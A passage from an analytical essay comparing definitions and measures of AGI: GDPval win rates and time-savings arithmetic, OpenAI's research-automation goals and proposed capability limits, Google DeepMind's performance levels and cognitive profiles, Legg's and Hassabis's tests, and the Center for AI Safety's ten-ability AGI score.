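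These figures count ties as wins for the machine, so a machine equal to the professionals would score above 50% if any comparisons were tied. If graders called 10% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, the machine would win 45%, tie 10% and score 55%. The professionals won 52.4% of comparisons outright against Claude Opus 4.1, so it was a little further behind them than its score of 47.6% suggests.

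GDPval compares a model with a different specialist in each occupation. The model competes with a film editor at editing film and with a compliance officer at compliance, but neither specialist has to do the other's job. If one compliance officer took the whole test, she might win half of her own five tasks and, on a generous estimate, 10% of the other 215, for a score of (2.5 + 21.5) ÷ 220, or about 11%. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would put her far below Claude Opus 4.1. A model that was still "approaching" the experts in 2025 was therefore probably already well ahead of any one of them across these tasks.

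An average over 44 occupations doesn't show whether a model meets the charter's standard, though. "Most" requires the model to outperform humans in more than half the work, and a model with a high average could still usually lose in some occupations. In the first results, the strongest models nearly matched humans in government, retail and wholesale trade but did much worse elsewhere.

GDPval also leaves out much of what the charter means by "highly autonomous". Each request contains all the necessary context, so the model never has to get information from a colleague or work out what the client wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing context. The benchmark excludes physical work and tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or a company's own software.

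Some of the score may reflect neat layout. Claude did better on slides and PDFs than on plain text, and The Decoder suggests that graders rewarded good formatting even when the content was no better. Patwardhan and colleagues found that instructing GPT-5 to check its formatting and avoid wordiness, among other things, raised its win rate by about five percentage points, although the model had learned nothing new. But clients care whether a table runs off the page, so a test of real work should consider appearance.

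The newest published result compares AI models with each other and involves no people. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported results from an adapted version of GDPval that rates models in Elo points, a system borrowed from chess. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual formula, graders would prefer the older model about 56% of the time. The gap may partly reflect effort, since GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and the older model took 45. The result can help a customer choose between the two models, but it can't show how either compares with a professional.

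### How much time the machine saves

A model that equals a professional half the time doesn't do half of a professional's work, because someone has to find out which half is good. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected time per task for an employer who tries the model once, has an expert review the result and has the expert redo the task if it isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

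where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time a human needs. On the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39%. The total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The employer finishes the work only 1.12 times as fast as before, with a model that is 90 times as fast.

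If we put GPT-5.5's 84.9% into the same formula, keep the other numbers and count ties as usable, the total falls to about 175 minutes, which makes the work 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never lost would make it only 3.6 times as fast if an expert still spent 109 minutes checking each product. Further gains would have to come from less checking, and how much checking can be cut depends on how bad the worst mistakes are.

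Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 products that had lost their comparisons. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category that included insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. Catastrophic products made up fewer than 2 in 100 of all GPT-5's products. A win rate counts a catastrophic mistake and a slightly worse slide as the same loss, although a human employee who made a catastrophic mistake in every fiftieth piece of work might lose their job.

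### Is work the right thing to count?

Most people who care about AGI care about how it will affect them, and much of that effect will come through work. If a machine can do most paid work better than people can, wages, taxes and political power may change whether or not it is intelligent in some deeper sense. An economic standard also answers part of Majumdar's objection that "human-level" comes with no agreed tasks or weights. GDPval takes its tasks from real occupations and could weight them by wages, so the machine's builders don't choose which abilities matter. By contrast, researchers usually invent test questions themselves, and a machine can do well on them without being very useful.

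Wages are a poor measure of some kinds of work. A standard based on them gives no credit for looking after one's own children or an elderly parent, because that work is unpaid. A machine that did the work of highly paid consultants would also score higher than one that provided the same number of hours of care in a nursing home, so developers who pursue a high score will automate consulting first.

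The standard also changes when a machine succeeds. Suppose a machine outperforms people at work that accounts for $55 of every $100 employers pay, so it qualifies as AGI. Competition between AI companies then cuts the price of that work by 80%, to $11. The remaining work still costs $45, so the machine's share falls to 11 ÷ 56, or about 20%, and it no longer does most economically valuable work, even though it is as capable as before. Fixing the list and the prices at a certain date, much as GDPval uses wages from May 2024, avoids this problem, but the standard then describes an economy that no longer exists.

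Companies may also take years to adopt a machine that is already good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues mention electricity and airplanes, whose effects on the economy took years or decades to spread. Anyone waiting for AGI to show up in profits or employment figures would notice it late. This delay is a good reason to test the machine directly, as GDPval does, and another reason to doubt the $100 billion threshold.

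Some critics would drop the term. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". OpenAI's standard is more definite than a slogan, but OpenAI sells the machines being judged, and it also chose the standard, wrote the test and, until 2025, had the sole right to declare that it had passed.

### From a research intern to a research lab

OpenAI's most specific recent goals concern a single occupation, AI research. The Information reported that in an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI systems would be able to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028.

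On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition uses a skilled researcher as the standard for the size of the tasks and an intern as the standard for supervision, so the system may be far faster than any intern and still need as much guidance.

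By OpenAI's figures, it needs a good deal of human help. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and doesn't mean they have replaced three researchers. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds a day to the total. OpenAI also took these measurements itself, using an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

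OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". That would compare AI with a group of researchers working together rather than with one researcher. Copies of an AI that matches a good intern would not automatically work together this way, since a large group of interns would not either.

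OpenAI puts automating AI research first because a machine that does this job could help build better machines for other jobs. If we count occupations as the charter does, automating AI research hardly matters, because it is a tiny part of the economy. OpenAI also hopes that automated researchers will work on safety. The company says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people doing the research. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

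### A ceiling set by people

In 2018 OpenAI wanted its machines to exceed human performance. In the autumn of 2026, after pausing training of its most capable models to work on safety, it proposed that human ability should also set a limit. It called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, meaning one whose goals fit ours, if it were vastly beyond our understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

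OpenAI suggests perplexity as the main measure, along with other evaluations, and calls it "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

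Perplexity is a single number that tends to fall fairly smoothly as developers train larger models, so they could agree on thresholds in advance. They would have to use the same text and count words in the same way. But further training by trial and error can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text, and a limit on perplexity would miss that improvement.

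Perplexity is also an odd measure for a limit "relative to people" because, unlike an IQ score, it isn't calculated relative to a population. To learn whether a model with a certain perplexity is, for example, slightly better than the best human scientists, someone would have to test both the model and the scientists on something else. OpenAI's proposal therefore still needs a human baseline, which the statement doesn't supply.

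The statement doesn't specify which people it means, either. No single person understands every part of an airliner, but a few thousand engineers together do, and they keep it under control. A limit relative to one person would therefore be much stricter than a limit relative to the institutions people can build. OpenAI's argument about control suggests using a group in between, the people whose job is to watch the model. The company does propose that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or whether people can still follow what the model is doing.

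Those people will probably use AI, as OpenAI's researchers already do. If human capability includes AI help, every new model makes its overseers more capable and raises the limit for the next one. *From AGI to ASI* avoided a similar circularity by comparing machines with today's humans, but OpenAI's proposal deliberately allows human capability to grow. To keep the limit from rising automatically with each new model, OpenAI would have to specify which tools the overseers may use.

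## Google DeepMind: percentiles of skilled adults and samples of ordinary adults

OpenAI's charter left open which humans a machine has to outperform. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind chose adults who already have the skill being tested as the comparison group. In 2026, they chose a cross-section of educated adults instead. Two of the laboratory's founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, disagree about how much a machine must be able to do to count as AGI.

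### Six levels in two columns

Morris and colleagues wanted to treat AGI as a series of stages instead of a single threshold, like the car industry's levels of driving automation. They grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on performance and sort them into two columns by breadth. The examples in the table are theirs and date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
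| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
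| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A general system is rated by the level it reaches on most tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues considered ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore classed these chatbots as "Emerging AGI".

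At Level 3, for example, a system must do at least as well as 90% of skilled adults. If the task is translating from Korean, the comparison therefore excludes people who don't know Korean.

Because of this rule, the same level can be easy or hard to reach, depending on how common the skill is. Suppose a share s of adults has a skill, and everyone who has it outscores everyone who doesn't. Someone at percentile q of the skilled group is then at percentile

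100 − s(100 − q)

of all adults. If one adult in five has the skill, the median practitioner is at 100 − 0.2 × 50, or the 90th percentile of the whole population.

| Share of adults who have the skill | Rank of the median skilled adult among all adults |
|---|---|
| 90% | 55th percentile |
| 20% | 90th percentile |
| 1% | 99.5th percentile |

A machine that is Competent at reading may be only slightly better than the average adult, but one that is Competent at a specialty with few practitioners outperforms 199 out of 200 adults.

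### Why no person is a Competent AGI

The skilled-adult rule makes Level 2 much harder than the word "competent" suggests. Suppose the list has 100 tasks and a woman has learned to do 20 of them. Since half of all practitioners are above the median, we would expect her to be better than the median practitioner at 10. A Competent AGI has to reach the median on most of the 100 tasks, which means at least 51, more than five times as many as she does.

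The requirement is probably higher. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, but they expect "a very high percentage", though not 100%. At 90 tasks out of 100, the machine would have to pass nine times as many tasks as the woman in the example. They argue that 100% would be too strict, partly because individual people are generally intelligent without performing consistently on every task. But the woman passes 10% of the tasks, so a comparison with individual people supports a far lower requirement than the one they expect.

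Even if she learned all 100 skills, she might not qualify. If her rank among the practitioners of each skill were random, she would be above the median in about 50. She would have a little less than a half chance of reaching 51 and practically no chance of reaching 90.

Still, there is a good reason to count only skilled adults. If everyone counted, the median score for translating from Korean would be zero in most countries, and a machine that could translate only ten words would beat it. That comparison wouldn't help someone who needs a contract translated, because they would otherwise hire a skilled adult.

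Morris and colleagues also match their levels to other people's definitions, but two of these matches are questionable. They say Competent AGI fits Legg's standard of what people can typically do, but people typically can't do a task as well as its median practitioner unless they practice it themselves. They match OpenAI's charter with Virtuoso AGI, two levels above Competent, although a machine somewhat better than the average worker in most jobs would arguably meet the charter's wording.

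Google DeepMind also uses ordinary people as the standard for showing that a system is not an AGI. A critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A machine that matched the median lawyer, doctor and programmer could still fail this test if it couldn't follow a simple set of directions.

The paper doesn't include a test. Its authors recommend a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to, because nobody could list everything a general intelligence can do.

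### Ten abilities and a sample of adults

Burnell and colleagues, whose co-authors include Morris and Legg, took a different approach in March 2026. They began with ten mental abilities from research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory, including knowledge of facts
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
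- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Problem solving and social cognition, the ability to understand other people and respond suitably, draw on several of the basic abilities at once.

To compare a system with people, researchers would follow three stages:

1. They give the system a wide range of tasks for each ability. The tasks stay private, so that the system can't have learned the answers in training, and an independent third party checks both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for machines.
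2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. The researchers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each ability. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

The protocol needs a distribution of human scores, whereas the AGI score in *A Definition of AGI* compares a machine with one well-educated adult. Google's announcement, by Burnell and colleagues, describes the sample only as demographically representative of adults. The paper adds that they should have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree. Burnell and colleagues want to sample widely, but they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which often require things people learn at school. This requirement excludes many of the world's adults and probably raises the median, since people with less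 schooling tend to do worse on written tests.

The equal-tools rule can be hard to apply. A system that can search the internet may do well on a test of memory for historical facts without remembering any of them. If the people can search too, the comparison is fair, but the test no longer measures memory. Burnell and colleagues propose deciding such cases test by test.

Google DeepMind illustrates its method with three imaginary systems. One has clear weaknesses, one scores above the human median on all ten abilities, and one scores above the best person in the sample on all ten. Google DeepMind has not published a profile of a real system.

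### What changes when the group is ordinary adults

The switch makes specialist knowledge much easier for a machine to match. Knowledge of law, medicine and finance counts toward memory, and few people in a representative sample will know much about any of them. A machine could beat the median with a fraction of a doctor's knowledge, whereas the 2023 rule would require it to match doctors. The switch makes little difference for attention or ordinary conversation, because nearly every adult has the skill and s in the formula is close to 1. The change most helps machines trained on large amounts of text, which include all large language models.

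In a cognitive profile, on the other hand, a machine can't make up for a missing ability with strengths elsewhere. Learning is one of the ten results, so a system that never learned anything after its training would get a visibly low score there. The same system could still reach the median on most of 100 tasks and qualify as a Competent AGI, unless the testers made learning compulsory. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a significant weakness in even one ability will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

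Even the median is a demanding standard when it applies to all ten abilities at once. Half the sample is above it on any one ability. If the abilities were unrelated, only (1/2)¹⁰, or one person in 1,024, would be above it on all ten, while half would be if the abilities were perfectly correlated. The actual share is somewhere in between, so a machine that scores just above the median on every ability has a more even set of abilities than most people.

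For the same reason, Burnell and colleagues overstate this machine's abilities when they say it matches the capabilities of at least 50% of the sample. It matches half the people on each ability, but they may be a different half each time. For example, a person with a poor memory and excellent social skills would still beat it on social skills.

The sample maximum has the opposite weakness. A random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 0.1% chance of including someone from the top one in a million in a given field, so a machine could beat everyone in it and still be far behind the best physicist or novelist. The maximum also depends partly on how many people the researchers test, since doubling the sample would tend to raise it but leave the median roughly unchanged. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate, and would want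 further checks before concluding that such a machine surpasses people in general.

### A competition to write the tests

Several of the ten abilities lacked good tests. Burnell and colleagues found the largest gaps in tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google worked with Kaggle, a website that runs data science competitions, to offer $200,000 in prizes for tests of these five. Entries were open from March 17 to April 16, 2026, and Google scheduled the results for June 1. The two best entries in each category were to receive $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each.

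*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by someone who entered the executive functions category, says Google wanted new tests because existing ones don't separate recall from reasoning, so a high score may only mean that the model's training data included similar problems.

Kaggle let the entrants try their tests on leading AI models, but recruiting a representative sample of adults is a separate and more expensive job. Until someone does it, the tests can only compare models with one another, not with people.

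### Estimating how the whole world would score

Researchers outside Google have looked for a cheaper way to get a human baseline. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate how the world's population would do on a question that only a small group had answered.

They used the rating scales of ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), described in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), ADeLe covers 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks and rates each on 18 scales, such as how much attention or specialist knowledge it requires. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more.

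As a rule of thumb, each step up a scale was supposed to make a question ten times rarer to solve. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, B the base of the scale and L the level, then roughly

p = B^(−L).

With a base of 10, one person in 10 succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Nobody had checked these figures against people, and they might differ for each ability.

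Romero and colleagues collected people's results on school tests, including the international PISA and TIMSS studies, and on reasoning tests such as ICAR, a public set of puzzles. For each question, they gave a language model a description of the group tested and the share who answered correctly. The model then estimated what share of people worldwide would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, language and what people forget after they leave school.

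They could check this method only where they already knew the answer. They gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the results of the full sample. On ICAR the estimates were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, whereas using the subgroup's score as the estimate would have given an error of about 7 points.

On TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in dozens of countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true scores was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted scores had a correlation of about 0.83, so they ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately than the adjusted estimates did.

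Romero and colleagues think better models may overcome this problem. But the TIMSS result is more relevant here, because the world's population is even more varied than the children in TIMSS. Going from 15-year-olds in school to everyone alive is also a much bigger leap than going from part of a sample to the whole. The researchers acknowledge that language models have a Western and English-speaking bias and that the errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance.

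Their estimates suggest that a single base of 10 is wrong. The estimated base was about 32 for "volume", or how much material a question involves, and about 5.1 for knowledge. At level 3, about one person in 33,000 would solve a volume question, compared with about one in 130 for a knowledge question. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so higher-rated questions were hardly any harder for people. For social cognition, higher-rated questions were even easier, probably because there were too few hard examples.

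A machine at level 3 on two scales may therefore rank far higher among people on one than on the other. After correcting for this, Romero and colleagues found that current AI systems are further ahead of humans in knowledge than in other abilities. This supports the suspicion that comparing machines with ordinary people makes them look better in knowledge than in other abilities.

### Legg's minimal AGI

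Legg sees minimal AGI, which can do what people typically can, as a step toward full AGI and then superintelligence. Full AGI covers everything the human mind has achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* reports that he saw a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later.

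Legg proposes to test for minimal AGI in two steps. The system first has to pass a broad set of tasks that people can typically do. Teams of people then get full access to it and spend months looking for a typical task that it fails. If they can't find one, it passes. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he granted that some undiscovered failure might remain, but said he would still call the machine an AGI for all practical purposes.

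Developers can't train a system for this test in advance, because nobody knows which tasks the teams will think of. But the result depends on how hard the teams look for tasks the system can't do, and on what they accept as typical. A system that can't read an X-ray should still pass, because most people can't either.

### Hassabis's Einstein test

Hassabis sets a much higher standard than Legg or Morris and colleagues, who don't require an AGI to have genius or a body. He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026 and is now its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he told Kantrowitz (2026) that an AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". It should be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new kind of art, as Picasso did. He would also require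 physical skill and gave elite athletes as his example.

Hassabis is less impressed by a system that proves a mathematician's conjecture than by one that comes up with an important conjecture of its own. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Even that would not meet Hassabis's standard, because people had already posed the problem.

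Hassabis has turned the idea into a test. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October he used an earlier cutoff. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a system that has to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what people knew up to 1901.

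The newer version is fairer. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects, as well as a first prediction that gravity bends light, so a machine with the later cutoff could draw on his own early work toward the answer. In both versions, a machine might fail because it had too little training text, since far less survives from before 1911 than language models normally train on. A machine that passed would have shown genius only in physics. It might still paint badly or misjudge people, and Hassabis's definition requires the full range of abilities.

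### The objection that almost nobody would qualify

When Hassabis described his standard, Kantrowitz replied that most people would call such a machine superintelligent. NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article about the Einstein test, attributes a similar objection to Elon Musk, who reportedly argued that Einstein was a rare exception and that matching him goes far beyond general human intelligence.

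The objection is stronger than either of them made it, because Einstein would fail too. He founded no school of painting and won no Olympic medals. If people are our main example of general intelligence, a definition that excludes all of them is a strange use of the term. It could also mislead the public. A machine that did most office work better than the people now doing it would change millions of lives, but by that definition Hassabis could correctly say it was not AGI.

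He answers that human brains have done all these things. He told Kantrowitz that great discoveries are rare but possible with "the human brain architecture", and that building a machine with the same range was the original goal of AI. He reserves "superintelligence" for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or taking in data directly from weather satellites.

This shows that each achievement is possible for some brain, but no brain has managed them all. Hassabis's machine would combine the abilities of the most gifted people in history. He could reply that he is comparing the machine with the brain's general design, which produced both Einstein and Picasso. In that case, the machine's design should be judged the same way. Developers could train one copy for physics and another for painting, and the design would pass if each copy succeeded.

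Hassabis's standard makes more sense given what he wants AGI for. In Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he says his aim was always to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, starting with science. A machine with typical human abilities would not advance physics much. The standard also affects what his laboratory works on. Although he rejects Yann LeCun's view that language models are a dead end, he thinks AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. A company that cared only about office work might fund different research.

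Apart from the physical skills, Hassabis's AGI is much the same as Legg's full AGI, so the founders disagree mainly about which milestone to call AGI. The disagreement still matters because people who hear only the term can't tell which milestone is meant. In September 2026, Google DeepMind launched an institute to debate the consequences of AGI, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported the company's view that AGI is close. That could mean a machine that handles ordinary mental tasks is close, or one that could have discovered relativity.

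At the start of 2026, Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts were consistent. If minimal AGI, a machine that can do what most people can, arrived in 2028, Legg's full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034, and Hassabis expected his AGI between 2031 and 2036. By October, Hassabis had shortened his estimate to two or three years, which means 2028 or 2029 according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He still meant a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, but he now expects it at about the time Legg gave even odds for minimal AGI.

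That is a large change for someone who said in January that AI systems were "nowhere near" the creativity of Picasso or Mozart. Progress in AI agents explains part of it. But Tom's Guide also reports that he admitted some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason to treat the new date with some caution.

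## The Center for AI Safety definition: one well-educated adult

Google DeepMind's levels compare a machine with a different group of skilled people for each task. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published *A Definition of AGI* with 32 co-authors. The paper uses one person as the standard, requiring an AGI to have at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who studies intelligence tests.

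The Center for AI Safety definition is clearer than most about its comparison group. The machine needs abilities that educated people often have, "not a superhuman aggregate" of everything such people collectively know and can do. Under this definition, the composite expert in the earlier table of five people and five tests would be irrelevant. Chloe's skill in diagnosis would be too, because most educated adults can't diagnose an illness.

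### A map of human abilities

Hendrycks and his co-authors turned "versatility" into a list of abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. Suppose thousands of people take 40 short tests, and those who can repeat long strings of digits are also good at reversing lists of words, but only slightly better than others at vocabulary. The digit and list tests then probably draw on a shared ability that the vocabulary test mostly doesn't require. Psychologists have done such studies for over a century.

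CHC theory arranges the results in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as naming objects quickly or finding a path through a maze. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallized knowledge, which they have learned. The top level is a single general ability, the g factor. Nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this approach, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025).

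The broad abilities also change differently with age, which is a reason to measure them separately. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) note in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that fluid reasoning generally peaks and declines earlier in life, while crystallized knowledge lasts longer. Some psychologists criticize the theory, and Hendrycks and his co-authors refer readers to two of their articles without answering them.

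### How a machine earns its points

The AGI score covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors scored two OpenAI models.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
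| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Judge which of several shapes is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
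| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say which of two numbers is larger, as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has several parts, mostly worth one to four points. The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. Many parts have a numerical pass mark:

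- For arithmetic, a machine earns both points if it answers more than 95% of a standard set of school word problems correctly.
- On Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles about patterns of shapes, it earns nothing below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. It takes the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, for up to four points.
- It earns two points for transcribing clear speech with fewer errors than people make, which means getting fewer than 5.83% of the words wrong, and two more for doing as well as people on harder recordings.
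- On tests of speed, it has to match the average well-educated adult, and time it spends "thinking" counts against it.

A machine can improve a great deal without raising its score. To earn four points for not making things up, it needs a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of them. A successor that cut this rate to 6% would still earn none of the four points.

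### Full marks for knowledge, none for new memories

General knowledge can add at most 10 points to a machine's score, and GPT-4 already had 8 of them. The scoring rules also limit how much specialist knowledge counts. They list twelve subjects taught in American high schools: three sciences, five social sciences and four kinds of history. Top marks in two subjects from each group earn all six points available for these subjects. A machine that has mastered all twelve and also knows medicine and Korean contract law gets the same six points. This is sensible if the comparison is with one adult, who couldn't be expected to know all of that.

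Only one of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from general knowledge. Ten came from images and sound, which GPT-4 could not process in these tests. The other 19 came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and working memory.

Neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories. In most of these tests, the model learns something in one session and has to recall it in a new one, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. It might have to remember a phone number, the plot of a short story or which of several fictional people is a botanist. Within a session, a model can use its context window, the text it can take in at once. In recent models the window is long enough for a whole book, but the model starts the next session without that text.

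Developers get around this by feeding the model long records of earlier work or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use one ability to make up for a lack of another, and argue that they fail when a task builds up context over days or weeks. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott consider memory storage the only gap that needs a breakthrough and expect ordinary engineering to close the others. Spatial reasoning, for example, has already improved. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of one test, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4o fifteen months earlier and an average of 88.9% for people.

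In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4, running in software that lets it work as an agent, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he doubts that it would reach 100%. He did not test it. Anyone can try most of the tasks on a newer model, but Hendrycks and his co-authors keep their two sets of Raven's puzzles private, so an outsider can't repeat the whole assessment exactly. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

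### What a zero does to an average

The AGI score is an arithmetic mean, so a point in one ability makes up for a missing point in any other. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and his co-authors admit that this score could be misleading, because the system would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. Khoja and Hiscott go further and say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest ability, which is hard to reconcile with averaging the scores.

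A geometric mean treats weak links more severely. We multiply the ten scores, each written as a fraction of its maximum, and take the tenth root. For GPT-5 this gives

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0.

The zero for memory storage wipes out everything else, including the perfect scores in mathematics and in reading and writing.

Fourati proposed a compromise based on a family of means,

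M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p),

where each s is a score. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls toward 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and negative values of p are harsher still. Fourati takes the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (His 58% is one point above the total in the current version of the definition.) The amnesiac system with 90% would get about 38%.

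Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. A single score of zero would make the mean zero, so he replaces any zero with one millionth. The result depends heavily on this choice, as putting different values for memory storage into the current scores shows.

| Score for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0% |
| One millionth (0.0001%) | 57% | 15% |
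| 1% | 57.1% | 39% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |

Nobody can measure a machine's memory finely enough to tell the first two rows apart, or perhaps even the first three. The last row shows an improvement that Fourati considers for a hypothetical GPT-6. With the other nine abilities unchanged, it adds only three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from zero to 54%. If we leave out memory storage, the arithmetic mean of the other nine scores is 63% and the geometric mean is 58%. Nearly all of the drop in the geometric mean therefore comes from one ability, and saying that GPT-5 can't store new memories describes the problem better than any average does.

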